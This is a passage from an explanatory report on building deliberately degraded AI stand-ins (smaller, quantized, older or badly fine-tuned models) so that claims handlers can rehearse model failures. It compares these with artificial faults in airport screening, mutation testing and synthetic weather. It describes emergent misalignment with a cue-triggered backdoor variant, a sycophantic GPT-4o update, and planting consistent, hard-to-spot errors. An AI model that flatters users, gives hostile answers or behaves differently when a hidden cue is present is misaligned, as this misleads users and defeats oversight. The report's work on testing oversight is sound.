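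A smaller model's extra errors are not spread evenly over subjects. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. For 16 of the models, they fitted this formula:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of weights, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The other letters are constants estimated from the data. The formula explained about 60% of the variation in quality. In three of the four model families, scores were 0.22 to 0.24 lower for a model with a tenth of the weights and about 0.08 lower for a topic with a tenth of the literature.

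Because the curve is flat at both ends, shrinking a model does little harm on topics it recalls very well or hardly at all, and most of the harm falls on topics in between. The insurer's smaller stand-in might still handle burst pipes but fail on an unusual clause in a marine policy, at least when it has to answer from memory without the policy's text.

Small and large models also get facts wrong for different reasons. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that the share of tested facts a model had never stored fell from 85% at one billion weights to 23% at 27 billion. The largest commercial models had stored 95–98% of the facts but often failed to recall them. If a handler tells the assistant to check again, a large model may recall the fact, but a small model that never stored it can only guess.

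*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) reports that larger models make fewer false statements at the start of a long answer, but that the rate then rises more steeply in relative terms. A smaller stand-in would probably make a larger share of its errors in the opening paragraphs of a letter, where a hurried handler is more likely to see them.

A smaller model may also be noticeable for reasons other than its accuracy. *Speculative Thinking* (2025) compared three sizes of one reasoning model and found that the small ones wrote much longer answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which software could tell larger and smaller models from the same family apart by their text about 80% of the time.

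To find out which claims the smaller model gets wrong, the insurer's engineer should run each claim several times. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021) compared ten small language models with ten large ones and found that average accuracy was stable from copy to copy, but results on individual cases were noisy. The copies were trained separately. A single finished model varies less, but random word choice still makes one run per claim unreliable.

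A smaller model is best suited to simulating events in which a smaller model actually takes over, such as an outage or a usage limit. It is less suited to simulating a bad update. Its quality is lower overall, by an amount that depends on the model chosen, and its errors are concentrated on rare knowledge and hard cases, while a real update may cause errors elsewhere.

### A quantized copy

Developers commonly store each weight as a 16-bit number. A simple way to quantize the weights to 4 bits is to split them into blocks and give each block a scale, s, equal to the largest absolute value in the block divided by 7. The software stores each weight w as q = round(w / s), a whole number from −7 to 7, and uses q × s in place of w when the model runs. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) describes several variants of this block-by-block rounding.

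Take a block of six weights whose largest is 0.70. The scale is 0.70 / 7 = 0.1.

| Original weight | Divided by 0.1 | Stored number | Weight in the quantized model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.7 |
| −0.53 | −5.3 | −5 | −0.5 |
| −0.32 | −3.2 | −3 | −0.3 |
| 0.26 | 2.6 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 0.18 | 1.8 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.0 |

Rounding changes no weight by more than 0.05, but the small errors add up. Suppose the model scores a possible next word by adding these six weights. Rounding raises the score from 0.33 to 0.40. If another word scores 0.36, the original model picks that word and the quantized copy picks the first. Rounding would make no difference if the other word scored 0.90, so quantization mostly changes close decisions.

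One unusually large weight makes the rounding coarser for its whole block. If the 0.70 weight were 2.10, the scale would be 0.3, and 0.26 and 0.18 would both round to 0.3. With 8 bits, the stored numbers can range from −127 to 127, so the steps are about eighteen times smaller.

In *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) tested quantized versions of five open models on 9,700 examples. Both 8-bit methods lowered scores by less than one percentage point on average, while three 4-bit methods lowered them by 1.8, 2.7 and 6.9 points. For short biographies, the 4-bit losses were 1.3 to 2.1 points, and the models satisfied the constraints on a short story about as well as before quantization.

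The largest losses came when a model had to find a fact in a very long text. One 4-bit method lowered Llama 3.1 70B's score on such a test by 59 points but raised the similarly sized Qwen 2.5 72B's by 0.6. Losses were usually larger in languages other than English. As a stand-in, the same quantized model would therefore perform differently for an insurer with long policies and customers in several languages than for one that handles short English letters.

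Quantization also hurts performance more on harder reasoning problems, according to *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025), although the paper recommends some 8-bit and 4-bit settings as lossless. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports that in up to 52% of failures, the quantized model had reached the right answer and then abandoned it. A handler might notice the longer wait for an answer before noticing any mistake.

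An engineer cannot reliably control a model's quality by choosing the number of bits. In *OWL* (2025), a test of what models remember from world literature, 8-bit quantization lowered Llama 3.1 70B's scores by up to 25 points on some translated passages, while a 4-bit version often matched the original model on the same kind of test. 2-bit copies are probably too damaged for a test of subtle decline. Almeida Felicio (2026) found in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* that 94–100% of their next-token choices differed from the original's.

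### Changed answers behind a steady average

A quantized copy can keep its average score and still answer many cases differently. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) calls a case a flip when its answer goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, count the two directions separately. With N test cases that each count equally, their formula comes down to:

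change in score = (newly right − newly wrong) / N

If the two counts are equal, the score does not change. Rababah and colleagues calculate how much models' answers can differ when their average score stays the same. Two models that each get 60% of cases right may both be right on as few as 20% of all cases. For the insurer, two models that each get 95% of 800 drafts right would make 40 errors each, which could fall on the same drafts or on entirely different ones.

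In practice, weakening a model can correct about as many answers as it spoils. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) reports on a model that judged which of two answers was better. Quantizing it to 4 bits changed 6.37% of its decisions. Of those, 94 became wrong and 96 became right, so accuracy rose by 0.07 points. In *Before the Flip*, Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) found that quantizing a model that answered questions about images changed 265 of its 9,000 answers, or about 3%, and hardly affected accuracy.

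Some of these changes would happen even without quantization. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) cites work by Blagojevich and Sunderland, who subtract the changes caused by restarting a model, grouping its requests differently or running it on other software. An engineer who compares the insurer's stand-in with its reference model should first compare the reference model with itself to measure how much its answers change anyway.

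Quantization tends to add errors where the original model was already unreliable. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites a study by Proskurina and colleagues in which the loss fell disproportionately on cases where the full model had low confidence. Almeida Felicio's comparison of 802 weakened copies of 19 models helps explain why. Standard compression methods disturbed close choices between tokens much as random noise would, and they pushed toward the original's choice about as often as away from it.

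Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, found a similar pattern in agents that handle customer requests with software tools. One agent, built on Google's Gemma-4-31B, sometimes called tools that were not on its list. After 4-bit quantization, these calls rose from 649 to 1,646. The quantized agent made the same mistakes more often, and only 0.18% of its wrong calls named a tool that the original had never wrongly called.

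The agent's final score fell by only 1.3 points, within the noise, because the benchmark allowed ten failed calls per task and the agent usually recovered. When the researchers counted a success only if the agent had made at most two failed calls, the gap grew to 16.7 points. If the insurer's assistant looks up policies with tools, a log of failed lookups may show damage that isn't visible in the finished letters. However, only two of the ten combinations of model and task showed significant damage.

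These results show that many of the errors quantization adds are in cases that experienced handlers already check. A real update, however, can break cases that handlers trust, so a team that copes with the quantized copy may do worse when such an update arrives.

Very small quantized models can also develop biases that large models are unlikely to share. In *Bits or permutations?* (2026), a 4-bit model with 0.6 billion weights favored certain positions in a list of answers, with a measured bias of 0.53, while its loss of accuracy alone predicted 0.06.

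Engineers often judge a quantized copy by its KL divergence, a quick-to-compute measure of how far its word probabilities have moved from the original's. Nikolić and colleagues, who work at a company that publishes quantized models, tested this measure on 28 copies of one Qwen model. Over the whole set, larger divergence went with lower scores (a rank correlation of −0.72), but among the 17 copies closest to the original, the correlation was zero. A designer who wants one of these mild copies for a subtle exercise therefore has to run them on the reference set.

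A quantized copy most resembles a compressed model that a provider has chosen to serve. Serving a compressed model could save the provider money, but it caused none of the confirmed incidents of 2025 and 2026. A quantized copy is a poorer match for the token-selection fault in Claude, although that fault also involved numerical precision, because the faulty software could drop the most probable token even when no other token was nearly as probable. Customers of a closed model cannot quantize it, because quantization requires the weights.

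### An older version

Switching back to an earlier version of the model seems a natural way to rehearse a bad update, because one version actually replaced the other. Whether it works depends on which cases changed between them.

Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, measure this with the negative flip rate:

negative flip rate = cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong / all cases

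Suppose the insurer's old model got 752 of 800 drafts right and the new one gets 760 right, a gain of one percentage point. The new model gets 28 drafts right that the old one got wrong, but gets 20 wrong that the old one got right, so its negative flip rate is 20 / 800 = 2.5%. A handler who had stopped checking drafts like those 20 is worse off, even though the new model is more accurate overall.

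Xie and colleagues studied updates to BERT, an earlier and much smaller kind of language model that sorts text into categories. Retraining the same model from a different random start changed its accuracy by less than one point on four tasks, but 2.3–4.2% of cases flipped from right to wrong (negative flips). On one task, a larger version was 0.35 points more accurate but had a negative flip rate of 2.82%. Training the new model partly to imitate the old one reduced negative flips by about a third.

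Those figures come from classification tasks, so the rate for today's drafting assistants could be quite different. Still, a provider's announcement that a new version is better on average does not show how many previously working cases it breaks.

If the insurer rehearses an update by returning to the old model, the handlers face the errors in the 28 drafts that the update fixed instead of those in the 20 that it broke. If the provider offers a preview of the next version, the insurer can rehearse better by having a few handlers use it before everyone switches. An older version exactly reproduces only an emergency rollback, such as OpenAI's return to the earlier GPT-4o.

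The old version may also be worse than the update it is meant to imitate, as the August version of Luna was. Providers retire old versions, so customers of a closed model may have few to choose from.

Open models give engineers more weakened versions to choose from. In *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe a Swiss family of models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The team has published the previous version, as well as copies from the middle of training and from separate stages of later training. An engineer could test several of these on the reference set and pick one that is only slightly worse than the finished model.

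An older version can also partly imitate input drift. Suppose the rules for flood claims changed this spring. A model whose training data ended last year would still apply the old rules to those claims, while its answers about burst pipes would remain sound. The current model will have the same problem after the next rule change. Unlike random errors, the older model's errors would be out of date in a plausible way.

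Using an older model works only when the answer depends on the model's memory. If the harness includes the new rules with each claim, the older model can read them. The older model may also be worse at reading and arithmetic, so the insurer should check its scores on claims that the new rules do not affect. If those scores are also lower than the current model's, the exercise combines the effects of stale knowledge and weaker general ability.

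### A deliberately bad fine-tune

An engineer can also train a finished model on examples with wrong answers until it tends to repeat that kind of mistake. Of the four methods, only this one lets the designer choose the subject of the errors. In principle, the insurer could have a model that mishandles flood exclusions and little else.

In practice, targeting a weakness is imprecise because a model uses many of the same weights for every subject. Training that makes one wrong answer more likely also changes answers on other subjects. The best-known demonstration is *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by Betley and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o to write computer code with hidden security flaws. On selected questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none.

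The same study shows that the spillover also depends on the context in which the model learns to give wrong answers. When the flawed code in the training data was requested for a security class, the broad change did not appear. In another version, the model learned to write flawed code only when a certain cue was present, and its hostile answers also depended on that cue. Designers can therefore confine bad behavior to some extent, but a test without the cue might miss it.

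Insecure code is very different from insurance letters, and training a model on innocent-looking arithmetic errors might affect its other behavior less. To find out, the insurer's engineer should test the model before and after training, using flood claims, related subjects such as storm damage, and requests that have nothing to do with claims, including some that a healthy model refuses. Nobody should use the model for real customers until those results are in.

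A bad fine-tune most resembles a mistake in the provider's own training, such as the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users. Designers can use it to imitate an update that failed in a known way, but not to predict how the next update will fail, because they have to choose the errors in advance.

### Weakening a closed model from outside

Most businesses rent a closed model and can't access its weights, but they can still weaken the product built around it or alter its answers before users see them.

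The simplest way to weaken a model is to lower its reasoning effort. Switching reasoning off completely has a severe effect. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, leading models failed to recall 26–34% of the tested facts directly, compared with 11–12% when they could reason first. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) compared the same models with reasoning on and off and found that reasoning helped as much with simple factual questions as with multi-step ones. A stand-in without reasoning may therefore fail on easy questions too.

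Mathematics scores also fall without reasoning. Xu and colleagues found that reasoning raised the smaller Apertus model's scores by up to 20 points. To simulate a mild decline, the insurer should lower the model's reasoning effort by one step, as Anthropic did in Claude Code, and measure how much performance drops on its own claims.

The engineer can also change the standing instructions, for example by imposing a tight word limit or telling the assistant to accept the handler's reading of a policy. The word limit copies a known fault in Claude Code, and the instruction to agree roughly imitates the sycophancy update. Instructions are easy to reverse, but they may have little effect on some models and an exaggerated effect on others.

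Removing earlier messages from the conversation imitates lost history. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models on tasks of increasing length and found that performance fell faster with each added step when the software limited how much text the model received. Removing messages should therefore do the most damage on long claims with many exchanges, and it may do none on a single request for a short letter.

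Finally, the gateway can alter the finished answers. In a set share of drafts, it could insert a stray foreign word, cut off the last paragraph or change an amount. The designer knows which drafts are wrong, so scoring the handlers is much easier. However, an altered amount may contradict the explanation beside it. A model that subtracts the customer's share of the loss twice usually writes a matching calculation, which makes the error harder to spot. A person can prepare consistent wrong drafts in advance, but this takes more work and suits an exercise with a fixed set of claims.

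### When to reproduce the fault itself

Of the ten incidents in the earlier table, only the sycophancy update and the Luna update are known to have started with a change to the model's weights. A designer who wants to rehearse the kinds of failure that providers have confirmed should therefore not begin with a weaker model.

If the insurer controls its own harness, it should reproduce harness faults directly. A smaller model would poorly imitate the bug that made Claude Code discard its earlier reasoning, because it would also fail in sessions that nobody had resumed after a break and might never show the forgetfulness that users noticed. Deleting the same kind of history reproduces the bug's errors in the kind of sessions it affected, and nobody has to guess how much to degrade the model.

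The insurer can often copy the symptom of a server fault but not its cause. For example, the gateway can insert stray Thai words, or imitate the misrouting of August 2025 by sending whole conversations to a weaker model, though the errors in those conversations would be only a guess at the real ones. An organization that runs an open model can also change the token-selection software so that it sometimes drops the most probable token, which is close to what happened to Claude.

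A weaker model is better when the insurer wants to rehearse a change in the model itself, or a decline whose cause nobody knows at first. Reproducing a known fault prepares people for that fault and perhaps for similar ones. A team that has learned to look for missing history could still overlook an update that makes the model worse at reading tables.

### Giving every organization the same errors

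A shared model is also dangerous because organizations that normally check one another can make the same mistake. Suppose two insurers must agree on who pays after a car accident, and each uses an assistant to read the same report. If only one assistant misreads it, the insurers will disagree and somebody will look again. But if both misread it in the same way, the insurers may settle on the wrong amount without a dispute.

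A joint exercise would lose this effect if each insurer built its own stand-in. Two stand-ins that each get 10% of 1,000 shared claims wrong would make 100 errors each. If their errors are unrelated, both would be wrong on only about 10 claims, and the second insurer could challenge the first's other 90 errors. If both insurers use the same stand-in with the same settings, nearly all of the 100 errors may occur at both companies, and disputes would reveal far fewer of them.

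Real models fall between these extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models often chose the same wrong answer, especially when they shared a developer or a similar design, or were highly accurate. In one comparison, a Google model and a model from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the study found no public statement of a direct link between them. Two insurers with different suppliers may therefore share more errors than they expect. But the overlap between two improvised stand-ins would still be accidental and would reveal little about a failure of the model that both insurers use.

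Participants who all use a 4-bit copy also need to use the same 4-bit method, because the three that Mekala and colleagues tested had average losses from 1.8 to 6.9 points. They need the same version, instructions and settings, and some claims in common. Even then, random word choice and differences between servers would produce some different answers.

The simplest arrangement is for the provider or an exercise coordinator to run one stand-in for everyone. If the exercise needs identical errors, the coordinator can generate the drafts once and give every participant the same text. This is somewhat less realistic, because each company's own harness would normally shape the answer, but it tests whether separate companies catch an error they all received.

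### Which stand-in suits which failure

| Real failure | Best available stand-in | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| A backup or lighter model takes over | The model that would really take over | Exact |
| The provider serves a compressed copy | A quantized copy made by the same method | Close, but only for models with public weights |
| An update is slightly worse overall | A smaller model with a measured, similar loss | Matches the size of the loss but probably not the errors |
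| An update breaks cases that used to work | **None fits**; a preview of the new version is better than any weaker model | Exact for that version if the provider offers a preview |
| An update makes the model flatter its users | An instruction to agree, or a bad fine-tune | Rough, and the fine-tune may spill into other behavior |
| Input drift | **No weaker model fits**; use the reference model with unfamiliar cases | Close if the cases are realistic; an older version can add outdated facts |
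| Requests go to the wrong servers | A weaker model that receives whole conversations | Matches the traffic but not the unknown errors |
| Stray words or characters appear | Altered answers at the gateway | Close |
| The software drops the most probable token | **None fits** a closed model; with an open model, reproduce the fault | Close for open models |
| Reasoning effort falls, or a bad instruction goes in | The same change to the reference model | Close to exact |
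| The conversation history disappears | The same deletion in the harness | Close to exact |
| Quality falls for an unknown reason | **None fits**, because nobody knows which errors to copy | A weaker model tests only the general response |
| Many organizations receive the same errors | One stand-in or one set of drafts for all participants | Close on common cases; separate stand-ins do not fit |

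## Studies in other fields that compared artificial faults with real ones

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of stand-ins with real model failures, so an insurer whose handlers cope well with a stand-in has to assume that they would also cope with a real failure. Other fields make similar assumptions. Airports insert pictures of bombs into X-ray images of real bags, software engineers add bugs to their own code to see whether their tests catch them, and machine-learning researchers add artificial fog to photographs. In each of these fields, researchers have compared the artificial faults with real ones, or at least with something closer to real.

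### Projected threats at airports

Airport security screeners search X-ray images of bags for guns, knives and bombs, which rarely appear. Many airports use threat image projection, software that adds a prerecorded image of a threat to some of these X-rays, usually for 1–4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether it had added one. If it had, the screener checks the X-ray image again without the added threat. If it had not, staff examine the bag itself.

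A screener's hit rate is the share of projected threats the screener finds. In the European Union, screeners with a low hit rate must take extra training, and some airports reward or penalize staff based on their hit rates. People have long asked whether the hit rate reflects skill at finding real threats. *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation* (Monichetti and Snyder, 2000) set out how the US Federal Aviation Administration would compare screeners' performance on projected and actual threats. Evidence from working airports remained scarce for another two decades.

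In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed 1,199,838 projected threats that 728 screeners at one European airport had seen over four years. They first measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects lasting differences between them rather than luck, such as a run of easy images. To estimate it, they split each screener's projected threats into two random halves, calculated a hit rate for each half and checked how closely the two rates agreed across all screeners. They repeated this 10,000 times.

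Reliability rises with the number of projected threats, and the airport's data closely followed a standard formula for this, the Spearman–Brown prediction:

new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of the original test and k is how many times longer the new test is. For example, if 50 projected threats give a reliability of 0.54, then 100 threats give 2 × 0.54 / 1.54, or about 0.70.

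Researchers usually want a reliability of at least 0.7 for comparing groups, and at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for an individual. At this airport, about 100 projected threats per screener were enough to reach 0.7, but only while the average hit rate stayed below 90%. As the hit rate rose over the four years, screeners' scores bunched together near the top and became less useful for telling screeners apart.

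| Period | Projected threats per screener for 0.7 | For 0.8 | For 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half-year | 93 | 159 | 357 |
| Eighth half-year | 189 | 324 | 728 |
| Average of all eight | 125 | 214 | 481 |

In the last half-year, no screener saw the 728 projected threats needed for a reliability of 0.9. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled over the four years or had learned to recognize the images, as little as 10% of which the airport replaced each year. An insurer that reused one stand-in every quarter would face the same ambiguity if its handlers' scores improved.

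### Checking projected threats against real objects

A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing, so Buser and colleagues compared hit rates with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which the airport sent people through security with real prohibited items hidden in their bags. Screeners found 79% of the items. Screeners whose hit rate on projected threats was one standard deviation higher had nearly 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. For a screener who would otherwise find 79% of the items, that means finding about 85%.

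That relationship is useful but modest, and the difficulty of the covert test mattered much more. In the study's statistical model, the odds of success in the hardest tests were about an eighth of those in the easiest. For a gun test in the model's baseline case, the chance of success falls from about 82% to 35%. If the insurer saw a similar pattern, its catch rate would depend more on which errors the stand-in makes than on which handlers take part.

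Screeners also found a larger share of the projected threats than of the items in covert tests, so the hit rate overstated how well they would do with real objects. Airports can still use the hit rate to compare screeners or to follow detection over time, but a screener who finds 90% of projected threats will probably find fewer than 90% of real ones.

Earlier results were mixed. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) reported reliabilities above 0.7 for checked baggage but no higher than 0.58 for cabin baggage. Buser and colleagues also cite a 2017 study by Mitroff and co-authors, who found a correlation of 0.31 between results on projected threats and on covert tests in one dataset and none in another. The 2025 result is based on far more data but comes from a single airport.

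Covert tests are also artificial, so the study compared one artificial fault with another, more realistic one. The airport's own quality-control team decided what to hide and where, and a determined attacker might hide it better. Airports could hardly make a better comparison, because real attacks are so rare.

### Projected threats that look artificial

Threat image projection software picks a threat image and its position at random, so the result can look odd. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 projected threats from their own airport. The screeners saw a visual flaw in 24% of the images, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay at an angle when everything around it was flat. They saw an implausible scenario in 26%, such as a gun on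 top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. At least one of these problems appeared in 34% of the images.

The problems affected 65% of images of trays of loose items, compared with 8% of images of bags and suitcases. A packed bag has so many overlapping objects that almost any position looks possible.

In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) showed the same images to 83 other screeners to find out whether the flaws helped them. Threats at an odd angle were easier to find, probably because a tilted object stands out before the viewer has recognized it. Threats that passed through other objects were no easier to find. A screener must already have made out both a bomb and a shoe to see that one passes through the other.

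The badly aligned images had a small overall effect. Riz à Porta and colleagues estimate that without them, the airport's miss rate would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%. Leaving out threats in uncluttered bags and trays made a much larger difference, lowering the detection rate by about 10 percentage points. These estimates depend on assumptions about which image features affect which others, because the researchers analyzed existing images instead of creating matched versions with and without each flaw.

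These results suggest that small giveaways matter less in designing an exercise than how hard the errors are to find. A stand-in that opens every letter with the same pleasantry may make a few handlers suspicious, but wrong amounts in two-line claims could inflate the catch rate much more. Stand-ins have an advantage here over planted errors because weaker models tend to make their extra mistakes on difficult cases, while a person planting errors may choose claims in which they are easy to see.

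### How inserted threats change vigilance

People miss rare things more often than common ones, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Airports use projected threats partly to counter this effect. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the target was to add a projected threat to 2.9% of bags, so a screener inspecting 1,000 bags would see about 29 of them and almost certainly no real bomb. The projected threats therefore raise the vigilance that the airport is using them to measure.

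Two people can have different hit rates because one sees better or because one is quicker to raise an alarm. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyze such decisions, separates these causes with two numbers:

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

H is the hit rate, F is the false alarm rate (the share of harmless cases a person flags), and z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Suppose one claims handler catches 90% of wrong drafts and rejects 10% of good ones, while another catches 80% and rejects about 4%. Both have a sensitivity of about 2.56, so they are equally good at telling good drafts from bad. The second handler has a higher criterion (0.44 compared with 0), so this person needs more evidence to reject a draft.

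*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, by 1.8 standard deviations on average. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not change reliably. Smaller studies tended to find larger increases in reluctance, which can be a sign that weaker results went unpublished, so the true increase may be smaller.

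Professional screeners also adjust to how often threats appear. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) describes an experiment in which 71 screeners each took two one-hour tests, with threats in 12.5% of the images in one and 50% in the other. At the higher rate, they found a larger share of the threats but also raised more false alarms. The researchers told them the rate beforehand, but their behavior still shifted over roughly the first 20 minutes as they experienced it. Claims handlers might likewise become more suspicious over an afternoon with a stand-in, even if nobody tells them about the exercise.

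Inserted targets can improve detection of real ones, but only if the two are alike. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to search screens of letters for a rare T or O. They mixed in extra screens that always contained a target and told the students afterwards where it was. In one experiment, this raised the share of real targets students found from 68.0% to 75.6%. In another, the extra targets were all the same letter, and students got better at finding only that letter. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter inserted most often.

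If the insurer keeps planting errors about flood exclusions and explaining them afterwards, its handlers may get better at checking flood exclusions but not arithmetic. Their improving scores would then be weak evidence of how they would handle an update that broke the arithmetic.

Researchers disagree about whether inserted targets make people better at searching or just more suspicious. Becker and colleagues saw no increase in false alarms, but their students raised so few that a small increase would have been hard to detect. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, described in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, and only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped. Those bursts also increased false alarms. The full title of *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having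 two people screen each case. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation of the misses, based on an experiment with 60 people. If that is right, an exercise could improve performance for a while just by making dull work more interesting.

Threat projection software usually cannot show whether screeners have become better at spotting threats or only more cautious, because it records only hits and misses. Screeners reject many bags for legitimate reasons such as oversized liquids, so Buser and colleagues could not calculate a false alarm rate. The insurer can measure false alarms by counting the good drafts its handlers reject during the exercise. If they catch more bad drafts but also reject twice as many good ones, they have probably become more cautious without becoming better at spotting errors.

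### Why timing matters more for a stand-in

Extra vigilance is less of a problem for airports because projection never stops. A screener would be in the same state of mind when a real bomb arrived. The covert tests also took place during projection, so they measured vigilance under the airport's normal working conditions.

An insurer that runs an exercise twice a year is in a different position. During the exercise, the stand-in raises the rate of bad drafts, as a real failure would, so some added vigilance is realistic. The increase in vigilance is probably also slight, because a stand-in that doubles the insurer's error rate from 5% to 10% changes it by only five percentage points, while the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined compared target rates 25 to 48 points apart.

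The larger distortion is likely to come after the exercise. Once handlers learn about it, they may check drafts more closely for some weeks, and a second exercise in that period would make them look better prepared than they usually are. A handler who has been through several exercises might also mistake a run of bad drafts for another drill and not report it. Similarly, Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever encounter projected threats may assume a bag is safe once the software shows that it added no threat.

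Buser also describes a four-month field study in which screeners worked for up to an hour at a time. Their hit rate fell over the session, but only when they had many images to inspect per minute. An exercise held during quiet hours, as Thread Transfer advises, may therefore show the handlers at their best.

### Small changes to working code

Software engineers write tests, short programs that run their code and check the results. To find out whether the tests would catch a bug, they can use mutation testing, in which a tool makes many copies of the code and introduces one small change into each. Engineers call a changed copy a mutant, and they say that the tests "kill" it if at least one test fails. *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (2021) defines the score as follows:

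mutation score = killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

An equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original code, so no test could kill it.

Suppose the insurer's payment software subtracts a fee from claims over $500, and the tool changes the rule to "$500 or more". Tests with claims of $400 and $900 give the same results as before, so the mutant survives unless a test with a claim of exactly $500 kills it.

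Early comparisons of mutants with real faults were encouraging. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) summarizes several. Daran and Thévenod-Fosse found that mutants and real faults produced similar errors and failures. Andrews and colleagues concluded that carefully selected mutants can give a good indication of how well a set of tests detects real faults.

Andrews and colleagues also found that bugs planted by hand could make a set of tests look worse at finding real faults than it was. At airports, the bias was in the opposite direction, because projected threats were easier to find than real objects. The insurer therefore cannot apply a standard discount to its results. A colleague asked to plant errors in drafts may invent subtle traps that a model would rarely produce, or blunders that anyone would see.

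The main objection to mutants concerns the size of the test suite, the full set of tests for a piece of software. A suite of 1,000 tests will usually kill more mutants than a suite of 10 and find more real bugs, so the two results rise together even if killing mutants reflects nothing beyond the number of tests. According to *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026), Papadakis and colleagues studied a large body of data and found only weak correlations between mutation scores and real fault detection once they controlled for suite size.

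The same problem could arise in an exercise. Handlers who spend ten minutes on each draft will probably catch more errors, both the stand-in's and real ones, than handlers who spend two. If time explains the whole difference, the insurer could have learned as much by timing the handlers. The insurer should record how long each handler spends on each draft and check whether handlers who take the same time still differ in how many errors they catch.

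*Oracles That Cannot Fail* points to one comparison that avoids the problem, in which engineers run the same tests twice under different conditions, so the number of tests cannot explain any change in the score. Comparing the same handlers before and after a training course has a similar advantage if the claims are equally hard and the handlers have the same amount of time for them.

Scores also depend on which faults are counted. In one of the paper's results, the tests caught 26% of all mutants but 41% of those in code that the tests ran. The insurer must likewise decide how to count wrong drafts that handlers sent without opening. It should count them as misses if it wants to know how many errors would reach customers, and leave them out if it wants to know how well handlers catch errors in the drafts they read.

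A tool that makes small edits to existing code can change "more than" to "at least", but it cannot easily reproduce the mistakes of a programmer who misunderstood the policy or forgot to write a whole step. Similarly, a weaker model is a poor imitation of a harness fault, such as the one that discarded Claude Code's reasoning.

### Artificial bad weather

Researchers who build vision systems for cars want to know how well their models will work in fog, snow and darkness. Collecting real photographs in all these conditions is expensive, so many researchers use software to alter clear photographs. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) tested whether altered photographs can stand in for real ones when evaluating models that label each part of a street scene as road, pedestrian, building and so on.

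One study tested models trained on one collection of street photographs, first on artificially altered images and then on real photographs taken in bad conditions. It found a "very strong positive correlation" between the two sets of scores. The correlation was higher still when the study judged each model by its worst result on any type of alteration instead of its average. The study concluded that researchers do not need to collect real images to study such changes in conditions. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) presents the same analysis in almost the same words, so it is not independent confirmation.

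The conclusion is broader than the evidence. The correlation means that models that do well in artificial fog also tend to do well in real bad weather. Every model could still lose twice as much accuracy in real bad weather as in artificial fog, and two models with the same score could fail on different parts of the scene. The researchers also knew which conditions they wanted to imitate, so their result does not show that artificial fog would predict how well a model works with an unfamiliar camera or a new kind of vehicle.

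The result gives some support to using more than one artificial fault. An insurer choosing between two monitoring tools could test both on a smaller model, a harness that cuts policies short, and a set of outdated drafts, and compare each tool's worst result as well as its average. A tool that detects only the smaller model may be reacting to that model's speed or style.

### What a stand-in would need in order to predict real performance

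In each of these fields, artificial faults were better for ranking than for predicting exact performance. They helped identify the better screeners, the more robust vision models and perhaps the better test suites, though software researchers dispute the last of these. A stand-in could plausibly help the insurer compare two offices or two ways of displaying drafts. But if its handlers catch 80% of the stand-in's errors, the insurer has no good reason to expect them to catch 80% in a real failure.

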